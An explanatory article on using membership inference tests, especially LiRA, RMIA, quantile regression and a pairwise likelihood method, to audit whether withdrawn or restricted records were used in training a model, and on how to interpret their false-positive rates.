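# Membership inference as an audit of restricted training data, and how to read its false-positive rate

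## What a membership inference audit tests

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. The tester feeds the record to the trained model and judges whether the response looks like the model's usual response to its training data or to data it was not trained on. Computer scientists developed the test as an attack on privacy, but an auditor can also use it to check for restricted records. These are records that were supposed to be excluded from training, or later removed from the model, because of a law, a contract, a policy or missing consent.

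Suppose a hospital has supplied patient records to the developer of a diagnostic model, which reads a patient's history and assigns a probability to each of a list of diagnoses. Clinics already use the model when the hospital withdraws 1,000 records because the patients have revoked their consent. The developer retrains the model, or says it has, and releases a new version. The hospital wants to know whether this version still reflects the withdrawn records, but it can't look for them inside the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that a single training example can't be found and deleted in a model's parameters the way a row can in a database. The hospital can, however, query the model.

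### The game and the null hypothesis

Researchers define the test as a game between a trainer and a tester. In the version in Carlini, Chien and colleagues' *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), the trainer draws a training set at random from a population of records and trains a model on it. The trainer then flips a coin. On heads, the trainer picks a record from the training set (a member); on tails, the trainer draws a fresh record from the same population (a non-member). The tester receives the record and its correct label, may query the model and draw more records from the population, and must guess how the coin landed.

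To make the guess, the tester reduces the model's response to one number, the score, and flags the record as a member if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score uses the loss, which measures how badly the model did on the record. If the diagnostic model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.98, the loss is −ln(0.98), about 0.02; at a probability of 0.60, it is about 0.51. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so a low loss suggests membership, but any competent model also has a low loss on an easy case. Stronger tests, such as the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), correct for this. LiRA compares a record's score with the scores it gets from shadow models, which the tester trains to imitate the audited one, some with the record and some without.

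The game is a hypothesis test in light disguise. The null hypothesis is that the record was not in the training data, and the tester looks for a score extreme enough to reject it. For a threshold t, with higher scores meaning more member-like, two probabilities describe the test:

- false-positive rate (FPR) = P(score > t, given that the record is a non-member)
- true-positive rate (TPR) = P(score > t, given that the record is a member)

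The first of these is a statement about a population. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) defines the null case as a record drawn independently from the same distribution as the training data. The trainer guarantees this in the game, but nobody guarantees it in an audit. Nobody decided at random which of the hospital's 1,000 patients would be in the training data, and people who revoke consent may be younger than the other patients, or sicker, or mostly from one psychiatric ward. The auditor has to find a comparison set of known non-members against which to judge the withdrawn records, and much of what can go wrong in a membership audit happens at this step. If the set comes from a different hospital, for example, the false-positive rate measured on it is the rate for that hospital's patients.

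The audit also differs from the game in how its records are chosen. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of such games, separates tests on randomly drawn records, which measure the risk to an average person, from tests on particular records given to the tester. The hospital's audit is the second kind. An outlier, such as a patient with a very rare combination of illnesses, can be far easier to detect than the average record.

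### Four outcomes, and the rates that come from them

Suppose the developer's retraining run left out 900 of the 1,000 records but kept the other 100 because of a mistake in a file list. Nobody at the hospital knows this. The auditor tests all 1,000 records, using a threshold meant to give a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data (members) | 40 true positives | 60 false negatives | 100 |
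| Not in the training data (non-members) | 9 false positives | 891 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 49 | 951 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate, also called the test's power, is 40 out of 100, or 40%. The false-positive rate is 9 out of 900, or 1%. For simplicity, this example assumes that the achieved false-positive rate, which the threshold produces on the audited model, equals the nominal rate, which the auditor aimed for.

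Precision is the share of flagged records that are members, here 40 out of 49, or about 82%. It depends on the two error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of tested records that are members, here 10%. A flagged record therefore has about an 82% chance of being a member, not 99%, even though the false-positive rate is 1%. If the developer had properly removed all 1,000 records, the same test would still flag about ten of them, all wrongly. The auditor sees only the bottom row of the table, which gives the total of 49 flags but not how many of them are members.

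Research papers often summarise a test by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen member scores as more member-like than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The AUC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that no auditor would use, so it can be badly misleading. Carlini and colleagues ran the simple loss test on an image classifier, with equal numbers of members and non-members, and it was right 60% of the time overall. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which the test marked most confidently as members, it was right only 48% of the time, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found no members at all. They also describe a hypothetical test that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses on everyone else. Its AUC is about 0.51, so someone who saw only that figure would reject the test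 even though its few positive findings are all correct.

### From pooled DNA to hospital discharge records

The idea was used in genetics before machine learning. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, asked whether a given person's DNA was in a mixture from many people. They used hundreds of thousands of SNPs, single positions in the genome where people commonly differ. At each SNP, they measured how far the person's genotype was from the average of a reference population and subtracted how far it was from the average of the mixture. A single difference gives almost no evidence, but the average over all the SNPs should be about zero if the person is not in the mixture and above zero if the person is.

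In simulations, the method could detect someone who had supplied a thousandth of the DNA in a mixture. In laboratory mixtures of more than 40 people, it identified every contributor with no false positives. But it already had both of the problems that modern membership inference has. The null hypothesis held only if the reference population matched the mixture in ancestry. And in mixtures of two people, the test also flagged the contributors' relatives, who were not in the mixture but resembled someone who was.

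The result mattered beyond forensics because genetic studies had been publishing averaged data, assuming that no one could tell whose data was included. If the averages come from patients with a rare disease, showing that a person's data is included reveals their diagnosis.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, applied the question to trained models. They assumed an attacker who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, and they introduced shadow models to train the attacker to recognise members. One of their targets was close to the hospital's case. They took 10,000 records at random from a public set of 67,330 Texas hospital stays and used a commercial Google service to train a model that predicted each patient's main procedure from the other details. The model was right for 66% of its training records and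 51% of new ones, so it had partly memorised its data. The attack classified membership correctly more than 70% of the time. For half of the 100 procedures, over 70% of the records it flagged were members, and for more than 20 procedures the share was over 85%.

Those precision figures come from a pool in which half of the records were members. Shokri and colleagues chose that balance to make guessing as uninformative as possible, which is sensible for comparing attacks. But an auditor has no reason to expect the same balance in the records being tested.

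### What changes when the attack becomes an audit

An attacker is an outsider looking for a few confident hits. The party running an audit may be the hospital, a regulator, an expert hired for a lawsuit, or the developer checking its own work, and the errors harm different people. False negatives often matter little to an attacker. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, someone extracting training data just recovers a little less of it. In the hospital's audit, a false negative means that a patient's record stays in a model the hospital has declared clean. A false positive means that a developer who kept its promise is accused, and perhaps leads to expensive, needless retraining. The choice of threshold determines how much of each risk to accept, and the developer and the patients have good reason to want different thresholds.

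Using membership inference as an audit rather than an attack also changes which objections to it matter. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, conclude that these attacks are a weak threat to privacy under realistic conditions. They object that attackers in the literature know implausibly much about their targets, but this has little force against a hospital, which holds the full records. They also object that an imprecise attack leaves the patient with plausible deniability, and they ask for a precision of at least 95% at a base rate of 10% before taking an attack seriously. This second objection applies fully to audits. The audit in the table has the same base rate and reaches 82% precision, which leaves the developer with plausible deniability when the hospital claims a record was used in training.

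Audits also differ in access to the model, and auditors may have much more of it than attackers. With the least access, the auditor sees only a label, the single most likely diagnosis, and has to work from right and wrong answers. If the model returns probabilities, the auditor can compute a loss. With the weights, the auditor can also examine the model's internals, for instance by calculating how its parameters would shift in response to a record. Salem and colleagues note that there are levels in between, since an outsider may know the model's architecture or the public model it was built from, and a service may cap the number of queries. Knowledge of the data matters too. *Why Train More?* (2023) assumes that a trusted auditor verifying a deletion knows both the whole dataset and the deleted record. The hospital knows its own records but would need the developer's cooperation to learn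 the rest of the dataset.

An earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the deletion, can help an auditor more than any refinement of the score. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fine-tuned small language models on a set of documents, repeated the fine-tuning without some of them, and tried to tell the deleted documents from the retained ones. The change in each document's loss between the two versions separated the groups almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99, while the loss from the released model alone did worse. But the auditor already knew that the first model had been trained on all of the documents, so the experiment tested only whether the auditor could identify which ones the developer had later dropped, which is a narrower question than whether the current model still reflects them.

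### Four questions that people confuse

A membership inference audit tests whether the developer ever used a record, and a later deletion does not change the answer. A high membership score is evidence of use but not proof, partly because of false positives and partly because models learn from near-copies. If another hospital supplied a second version of a patient's discharge summary, the model may respond to the withdrawn version as if it had trained on it. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that standard audits confuse use of an exact record with exposure to similar content, so a positive score alone cannot establish an individual copyright or licensing claim. Proving that the developer never used a record is even harder. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that different datasets can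 produce the same model, and argues that an audit of removal can verify only that the developer ran a particular procedure. Training logs and data inventories are therefore better places to look for evidence that a record was never used.

Another question is whether the present model still reflects the record, that is, whether it would behave differently if it had never been trained on it. The answer can be no even if the record was used in the past, because the developer may have retrained without it or its trace may be too faint to detect. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) found that texts used late in training tend to be easier to identify as members than those used early. A low score therefore leaves both questions partly open. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference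 in Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies image generators, also states that a negative result does not prove that an example was absent from training.

A membership score is a poor guide to whether anyone can get a record's content out of the model, which is likely to be what patients fear most. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked most confidently as members of one language model's training set, of which 713 were members. They gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each text and measured how likely it was to continue with the next 50. Even for the most exposed member, an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of seeing the true continuation. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports cases with a membership score of 0.97 and an extraction rate of zero.

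Successful extraction of memorised text shows that the text was in the training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that extraction also reproduces the text. A membership test can miss text that an extraction attempt would find. Gulati and Wunder warn that a score at chance level means only that this one detector could not distinguish training records from other records.

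A membership test cannot detect whether the model has the ability that the record would have taught it. Suppose the developer removes all 1,000 records flawlessly. The new model will probably still diagnose most of those patients correctly, as it is meant to, because it learned from thousands of similar ones. This ability can still be unwelcome. Bogen and colleagues describe a retrained model that reveals a person's state of health by combining what it learned from similar people with facts that a user types in. Removing the person's record does not prevent this. Shokri and colleagues explain that a model that generalises reveals things about everyone in a population, and that membership inference concerns only what more it reveals about its training records.

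Membership inference gives evidence about whether data was used in training and whether the model still carries traces of it. To learn whether the data can be extracted or whether the model has a particular ability, an auditor has to attempt the extraction or test the model on tasks that need the ability.

### Three kinds of restricted records

The reason a record is off limits determines which of these questions matters most. The hospital's 1,000 records are among those that people have asked to have deleted. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right to erasure, with exceptions. Machine-learning researchers often interpret this right as covering trained models as well as stored data, though Bogen and colleagues point out that this interpretation is still disputed. For such records, the most important question is whether the current model still reflects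 them.

Disputes over records that a developer used without permission, such as a songwriter's recordings or a newspaper's archive, are mostly about past use. The size of the claim also affects what an audit can test. A publisher can pool evidence from a whole catalogue to test whether the developer used the collection, but an individual owner cannot. *AudioTrace* (2026), which develops a test for audio models, cites this as its reason for working on single recordings.

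The remaining kind is records withheld for safety, because a model that learned from them might help people do serious harm. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created data. BDL-0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. BDL-1 covers data from which a model could learn the general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. BDL-2 covers data on properties such as host range, transmissibility and immune evasion for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, and BDL-3 covers the same kind of data for those likely to infect humans. BDL-4 covers data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than the known natural forms. The controls tighten with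 each level, up to screening users in advance and keeping the data inside secure computing environments.

Some evidence suggests that withholding such data works, at least for a while. Bloomfield and colleagues cite two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, whose developers left certain viral data out of training, and which performed poorly on related virus tasks as a result. When researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting other such sequences and which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity.

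The proposal's means of checking compliance include tamper-resistant logs of who opened or changed the data, watermarks for tracing a leaked copy to its source, decoy records that raise an alarm when someone accesses them, monitoring for unusual downloads, inspection of whatever leaves the secure environment, and committees that review how scientists classify their data. Membership inference is not among them. Nearly all of these measures monitor the data and the people handling it, so they would reveal little about a finished model of unknown origin. A membership test might add evidence that the model's developer had used a restricted sequence. The near-copy problem would be severe, however, since strains of the same virus can differ very little. The test also would not measure how dangerous the model is. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their levels might need revision if models come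 to generalise well enough from less restricted data, and a dangerous model that gained its abilities that way would correctly pass a membership audit.

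## Calibrating the test with shadow models

The simple loss test works badly because some records are easier than others for any model. Suppose one of the hospital's withdrawn patients has an ordinary pneumonia, which any competent model diagnoses correctly, and another has lupus, with scattered symptoms that models often misdiagnose. The audited model gives each correct diagnosis a probability of 0.97, so each record has a loss of about 0.03, and a single threshold must flag both or neither. Yet a model that never trained on the pneumonia record would probably do just as well on it, while such high confidence on the lupus record would be surprising from a model that had not trained on it.

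Besides flagging some easy non-members, the test misses some hard members. Suppose a patient's history points to the wrong diagnosis. A model that never trained on her record might give the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.10, and one that did might give it 0.60. Training made a large difference, but the loss of 0.51 on her record is still far too high for the test to flag her.

Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they compared the losses of models trained with it and without it. Some photographs were unusual but easy to memorise, and others were ordinary but hard to fit, so no single loss threshold suited them all. On their example classifier, the loss test did no better than chance at identifying members at any false-positive rate below 20%. It was much better at identifying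 non-members, since the 1% of photographs with the highest losses were all non-members. But that classifier had learned its training photographs almost perfectly. A model that gets only two thirds of its training records right, like the Texas hospital model, will have high losses on many members.

### Training models with known members

To judge whether 0.97 is surprising, the auditor needs to know how similar models' outputs differ between records they trained on and records they did not. In Shokri and colleagues' method, the auditor collects data resembling the audited model's training data, trains several shadow models on samples of it, and keeps a list of which records went into each. The auditor then queries every shadow model with its own training records and an equal number of other records, and labels the outputs "in" or "out". Next, the auditor trains an attack model, a classifier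 that learns to tell the two kinds apart, on these labelled outputs. Shokri and colleagues trained a separate attack model for each class, which for the hospital would mean one for each diagnosis. To test a record, the auditor passes the audited model's output for it to the attack model for its class.

"Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models" used between 10 and 100 shadow models, depending on the dataset. The attack worked best when their training data were real records from the same population as the audited model's. Without such records, the shadow models were trained on synthetic ones, generated either from published statistics, such as how often each feature occurs, or by querying the audited model. The query method starts with a random record, changes a few features at a time, and keeps the changes that make the model more confident of a chosen class. Against a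 Google-trained model that classified shoppers by their purchases, the attack had a median accuracy of 94%, and an accuracy of 90% with wholly synthetic shadow data.

The attack model still applies one rule to everyone with the same diagnosis, so it can't distinguish a typical case of lupus from a puzzling one. When Carlini and colleagues reran the attack on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found only 0.3% of the members.

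### Difficulty calibration

The obvious remedy is to measure how hard each record is and correct for it. Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, did this by subtraction:

calibrated score = score under the audited model − average score under shadow models trained without the record

If the score is the negative loss and a shadow model gives the lupus diagnosis a probability of 0.73, the lupus patient's calibrated score is −0.03 + 0.31 = 0.28. If the shadow model gives the pneumonia diagnosis a probability of 0.968, the pneumonia patient's calibrated score is about 0.002. The two records now have very different scores. This calibration requires training only one extra model, the number Watson and colleagues used in most of their experiments.

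Calibration raised the AUC of the loss test from 0.68 to 0.73 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.54 to 0.65 on a small set of German credit records. But on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes, the AUC fell from 0.911 to 0.903.

Subtracting an average creates new errors. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) found that calibration substantially raises the scores of some non-members with medium or high losses, which the plain loss test would have classified correctly. Training hardly improves the model's answer on a record that was already easy, so an easy member's calibrated score stays near zero. *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) points out that such members can be mixed in with hard non-members, and addresses this with a classifier that uses both the original and the calibrated score.

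The average also doesn't show how much the shadow models vary in the probability they give the lupus diagnosis. A gap of 0.28 is strong evidence if those probabilities are all near 0.73, but weak evidence if they range from 0.30 to 0.99.

### LiRA step by step

LiRA uses both the average and the spread. It rests on a result in statistics from 1933, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Suppose a tester knows how likely an observation is under each of two hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is

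Λ = probability density of the observation if the record was a member ÷ probability density of the observation if it was not

By the lemma, flagging a record when Λ exceeds a cut-off gives the highest true-positive rate of any test with the same false-positive rate.

In principle the observation is the entire trained model, but nobody can write down the probability of getting one particular set of weights out of a training run. Carlini and colleagues replaced the model with a single number, its confidence in the correct label, and estimated the two distributions of that number with shadow models:

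1. Draw many training sets at random from data like the audited model's, so that each tested record falls into about half of them, and train a shadow model on each set.
2. Query every shadow model with the record and note the probability p that it gives the correct label.
3. Transform each probability to log(p/(1−p)), using the natural logarithm.
4. Fit one normal distribution to the transformed scores from the shadow models trained with the record, and another to the scores from those trained without it.
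5. Query the audited model, transform its probability in the same way, and divide the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second.

The same shadow models serve every record at once, so testing all 1,000 withdrawn patients takes no more training than testing one.

Step 3 transforms the probabilities because they can't go above 1 and bunch up just below it, so no normal distribution fits them. The loss has a similar problem. The transformed score can take any value, and its distribution is usually close to normal. Computing it accurately requires precise outputs. If a model's interface rounds to two decimal places, probabilities of 0.996 and 0.99999 both appear as 1.00, although their transformed scores are 5.5 and 11.5. Carlini and colleagues found that, at very high confidence, adding up the probabilities of all the wrong labels is numerically safer than computing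 1 − p, but this requires the model's full list of probabilities.

For the lupus patient, the audited model's 0.97 becomes log(0.97/0.03), or about 3.48. Suppose the shadow models trained without her record average 1.0 and those trained with it average 3.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. At 3.48, the curve for models with the record has a height of 0.399 and the curve for models without it has a height of 0.0186. The likelihood ratio is about 21, so a score like this is 21 times as likely if the audited model trained on her record. (That isn't the same as odds of 21 to 1 that it did, which also depend on the base rate.)

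The pneumonia patient has the same score, 3.48. Suppose the shadow models trained without his record average 3.4 and those trained with it average 3.9, again with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is then about 0.9, which is almost no evidence either way. A wider spread also weakens the evidence. If the lupus patient's shadow scores had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, her ratio would fall from 21 to about 1.4.

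An auditor can work out how detectable a record is before querying the audited model. Carlini and colleagues divide the distance between the two averages by the sum of the two standard deviations. This gives 1.25 for the lupus record and only 0.25 for the pneumonia record, so any result from the audited model near the pneumonia record's usual range would be weak evidence of whether the model was trained on it.

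### What the lemma guarantees

The Neyman–Pearson lemma assumes that the tester knows both distributions exactly, but LiRA only estimates them. If the curve for models trained with the record is wrong, the test will miss some members that a better test would find, but the auditor can still calculate its false-positive rate correctly from the other curve. If the curve for models trained without the record is wrong, the false-positive rate will be wrong too. Suppose that models built exactly like the audited one, but without the lupus record, really had an average score of 1.5 rather than 1.0. About 2.4% of them would then score 3.48 or more, while the auditor would believe the figure was 0.7%.

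The guarantee also covers only tests based on this one number. An auditor who has the model's weights may be able to do better.

### The original results

LiRA was a large advance at low false-positive rates when Carlini and colleagues published it. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found 8.4% of the members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, while Watson and colleagues' calibrated loss found 1.3% and 5.4%. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, LiRA found 1.4% of the training sentences, hardly more than the calibrated loss's 1.1%. Its gain in overall accuracy was smaller. On CIFAR-10 it was right 63.8% of the time, about four percentage points more often than the plain loss test.

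Developers often train image classifiers on mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each photograph. Part of the gain came from querying the model with 18 such copies, which raised LiRA's true-positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 5.6% to 8.4%. This method may not carry over to hospital data, because a patient record has no obvious equivalent of a mirrored photograph.

These rates are averages over a whole dataset. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) argues that such averages are the wrong way to judge the risk to an individual. It gives the example of a "model" that only outputs whether one particular person was in its training data. In a standard evaluation on 50,000 records, that person adds at most 0.002 percentage points to the true-positive rate, so the model would appear private. Similarly, the lupus patient can learn little about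 the risk to her own record from an average of 8.4%.

Carlini and colleagues also chose the threshold for each false-positive rate using the audited model's true membership labels, which no auditor has. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) calls such thresholds optimistic and contrasts them with thresholds set on shadow models.

### The cheaper offline version

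In the full method, called online LiRA, half of the shadow models must train on the record being tested, so each new batch of withdrawn records requires a new batch of shadow models. For the hospital, this means training models on data whose use the patients have just refused, and the auditor would need legal advice first.

Offline LiRA uses only shadow models trained without the record. The auditor fits a single normal distribution to their scores and calculates the chance that a draw from it would be at least as high as the audited model's score. For the lupus patient, the audited model's score of 3.48 is 2.48 standard deviations above the average of 1.0, so the chance is about 0.7%. For the pneumonia patient, it is about 47%. The auditor can train these shadow models once, in advance, and reuse them for any later request, as long as none of them trained on the records in that request.

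The 0.7% is a proportion of models. If the developer trained 1,000 models without the lupus record, each on a different random sample of patients, about seven would be at least this confident about her diagnosis. The proportion of non-member patients who would score as high as she did on the audited model may differ. But if the curve is right for every patient, flagging everyone with a tail probability below 1% gives each non-member a 1% chance of being flagged, so the overall false-positive rate is also 1%.

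Of 128 shadow models that didn't train on the record, only about one on average would score above 3.48. An auditor who just counted them therefore couldn't tell a false-positive rate of 0.7% from one of 0.3% or 1.5%. As Carlini and colleagues note, a test based on counting can't aim for a rate below one divided by the number of shadow models. LiRA can go lower because it uses a normal curve to extrapolate from the middle of the distribution, where the auditor has data, to the tail, where there is hardly any.

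Researchers disagree about how much power the offline version loses. Carlini and colleagues reported a small loss, with the share of CIFAR-10 members detected falling from 8.4% to 7.1% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, ran the original code and got much weaker results. On CIFAR-10, they measured an AUC of 0.55 for offline LiRA with 127 shadow models, 0.72 for the online version with 254, and 0.58 for the plain loss test. They add that two earlier papers, one co-written by Shokri, show the same discrepancy, so an auditor should not rely on the 2021 figures for the offline test.

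### RMIA: comparing the record with other records

Zarifzadeh and colleagues argue that LiRA leaves out useful information, namely how the audited model behaves on other records that it did not train on. Their own test, RMIA (robust membership inference attack), first divides the audited model's confidence in a record by the average confidence of the shadow models. For the lupus patient this is roughly 0.97/0.73, or 1.33, and for the pneumonia patient it is close to 1. (The offline version adjusts the average upwards, to allow for the missing models trained with the record.) RMIA then calculates the same ratio for a large number of comparison records:

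RMIA score = share of comparison records whose ratio the tested record's ratio beats by at least a factor γ

If γ is 1 and the lupus patient's ratio is higher than those of 990 out of 1,000 comparison patients, her score is 0.99. With γ at 1, flagging scores of 0.99 or more gives an expected false-positive rate of 1% without relying on a normal curve, provided the comparison records are non-members from the same population as the tested ones.

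When the auditor can train only a few shadow models, RMIA does best. With just one on CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.69, compared with 0.53 for offline LiRA, and at a false-positive rate of 0.01% it identified 1.2% of members, compared with 0.5%. RMIA does need comparison records, and its AUC was 0.65 with 250 of them, 0.68 with 2,500 and 0.69 with 25,000. It also did better on unusual non-members. When Zarifzadeh and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model on photographs from a different collection, offline LiRA did little better than guessing, even with 127 shadow models, while RMIA did far better. This matters to the hospital if the patients who withdrew consent are not typical.

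The choice of γ is less settled. Zarifzadeh and colleagues report that small changes to it make little difference. But Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, found RMIA highly sensitive to γ at the strictest false-positive rates on CIFAR-10, and weaker than LiRA when γ was 1. Setting γ to 1 lets an auditor read the false-positive rate directly from the score, but it may also make the test weaker.

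### Quantile regression: no shadow models at all

*Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (Bertran, Tang et al., 2023) calibrates the test without shadow models. The auditor queries the audited model with records known to be non-members, then trains one new model to predict a score threshold from a record's features. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that only 1% of similar non-members exceed. The auditor flags a record if the audited model's score for it is above the predicted threshold.

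The new model learns to do this by minimising the pinball loss. With a target of 1%, this loss penalises a prediction that is too low 99 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the total loss is lowest when 1% of the scores exceed their predictions. A pneumonia patient gets a higher threshold than the lupus patient because the audited model is confident about most pneumonia patients, including those it never trained on.

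LiRA bases its false-positive rate on comparing the audited model with shadow models, whereas quantile regression compares the tested record with other records scored by the audited model, so the auditor doesn't need to know that model's architecture or training recipe. Bertran and colleagues prove that the achieved rate equals the nominal one under four conditions: the comparison records and the tested non-members come from the same distribution, the scores vary continuously, the regression model can shift all its predictions up or down together, and it minimises the pinball loss over the whole population. No auditor can meet the last condition with a finite sample, so Bertran and colleagues measured the false-positive rate on held-out non-members. They also show that with a flexible enough regression model the rate can hold within chosen groups, such as psychiatric and surgical patients,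 as well as overall.

The method's drawback is that it needs a lot of data. On CIFAR-10, with 25,000 known non-members, it did clearly worse than LiRA. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a base rate of 50%, its precision was 64%, against 94% for LiRA with eight shadow models. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, it beat LiRA with eight shadow models by 99.6% to 98.7%. On tables of census and other data, which look more like hospital records, it roughly matched LiRA with 16 to 64 shadow models, though results varied by task.

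### The pairwise likelihood method

Niu and colleagues combine LiRA's likelihood ratio with RMIA's comparison records. They calculate the logarithm of the ratio for every record and subtract each comparison record's value from the tested record's. They convert each difference to a p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large between two non-members. RMIA would give a narrow win and an overwhelming one equal weight. Their method instead converts each p-value to tan(π(0.5 − p)), which is 0 for a p-value of 0.5 and about 318 for a p-value of 0.001, and averages the results.

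This formula, known as the Cauchy combination, also gives a threshold without further data. For a nominal false-positive rate α, the threshold is tan(π(0.5 − α)), or about 31.8 for 1%. It is exact only if the p-values are uniform for non-members and independent, and they can't be independent because they all involve the same tested record. In Niu and colleagues' experiments on three image datasets, the achieved rate was below the nominal one every time, which is the safer direction for a developer facing an accusation. But the members, non-members and shadow data in those experiments all came from the same collection.

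The method has to estimate two averages and two standard deviations for every record, which takes many shadow models. Niu and colleagues measured the share of CIFAR-100 members that each test found at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, with half of the shadow models trained on each record:

| Shadow models | LiRA | RMIA | Pairwise likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 0.01% |
| 16 | 7.4% | 10.8% | 4.3% |
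| 64 | 10.7% | 11.8% | 13.2% |
| 254 | 11.6% | 12.7% | 16.8% |

The results typically varied by two or three percentage points from one audited model to the next, so the row for 64 shadow models is close to a tie. The new method is clearly the worst with four shadow models and the best with 254. It also did well on decision-tree models of shoppers' purchases, which are data more like the hospital's. For the deepest trees, it found 31% of members at the same false-positive rate, compared with 23% for RMIA and 4% for LiRA.

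### How many shadow models, and at what cost

Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for most of their datasets and 64 for ImageNet. They saw diminishing returns beyond 64. With fewer than 64, LiRA got worse quickly, mostly because a handful of scores gives a poor estimate of a standard deviation. In that case, they recommend estimating one standard deviation for all records together instead of one for each.

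They trained each CIFAR-10 model in six minutes, so training 256 would take about 26 hours on one machine. The training time for shadow models grows in proportion to that of the audited model. If the diagnostic model took a week to train, 64 shadow models would take 64 weeks on the same hardware, and for a large language model, training even one is usually impractical. Quantile regression took Bertran and colleagues about half an hour of processor time on the CIFAR datasets and 16 hours on ImageNet, or four hours and 128 hours including the search for good settings.

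If an auditor has the developer's training code and is testing a modestly sized model, online LiRA or the pairwise method with at least 64 shadow models is the strongest choice. RMIA makes more sense with only a few shadow models. An auditor who knows nothing about how the developer trained the model but has tens of thousands of known non-members can use quantile regression.

### The assumptions behind the calibration

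Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* that LiRA assumes the tester knows the data distribution, the model's architecture and the training algorithm. Their analysis also assumes that the tester trains enough shadow models to estimate the member and non-member distributions correctly, which they describe as a worst case for the model's owner. This assumption is sensible in a privacy study, where it is prudent to overestimate the attacker. But an auditor who overestimates the accuracy of the shadow models will also overestimate the strength of the evidence against the developer.

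The shadow data must come from the same distribution as the audited model's training data. Carlini and colleagues tested a mismatch by attacking a CIFAR-10 model with shadow models trained on ImageNet photographs of the same ten kinds of object. LiRA found fewer members at low false-positive rates, but its AUC rose, which they could not explain. Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that a similar mismatch affected every test they tried, and that RMIA still had the highest AUC and found the most members at low false-positive rates. Both groups measured how many members the tests found at the false-positive rates actually achieved. They did not measure how far those rates would be from the nominal rate if the threshold were set on mismatched shadow models, which matters more to the developer. If the hospital's auditor trains shadow models on patients from a richer district, with tidier records,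 the whole curve for models trained without the lupus record could be in the wrong place.

The shadow models also need an architecture and training recipe similar to those of the audited model. Small differences seem to do little harm. When Carlini and colleagues attacked a publicly available image classifier using smaller or larger shadow models from the same family, the true-positive rate fell from 5% to 4%. The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, hardly mattered. Wrong guesses about which altered copies of each photograph the developer had trained on had the largest effect. Bertran and colleagues, however, found that performance can drop sharply when the shadow models are much simpler than the audited one. A developer who is cooperating with an audit can remove most of this uncertainty by sharing the training code.

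LiRA and the pairwise method need transformed scores that are roughly normal. Niu and colleagues checked this with 127 shadow models on each side of the comparison, sorted the records by how well a normal distribution fitted their scores, and divided them into thirds. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the pairwise method found 9.6% of members in the best-fitting third and 7.5% in the worst, so it kept most of its power even where the fit was poor. The check is weaker evidence about tail probabilities, because 127 scores can show whether the middle of a distribution is roughly normal but not how many scores in a thousand lie far out.

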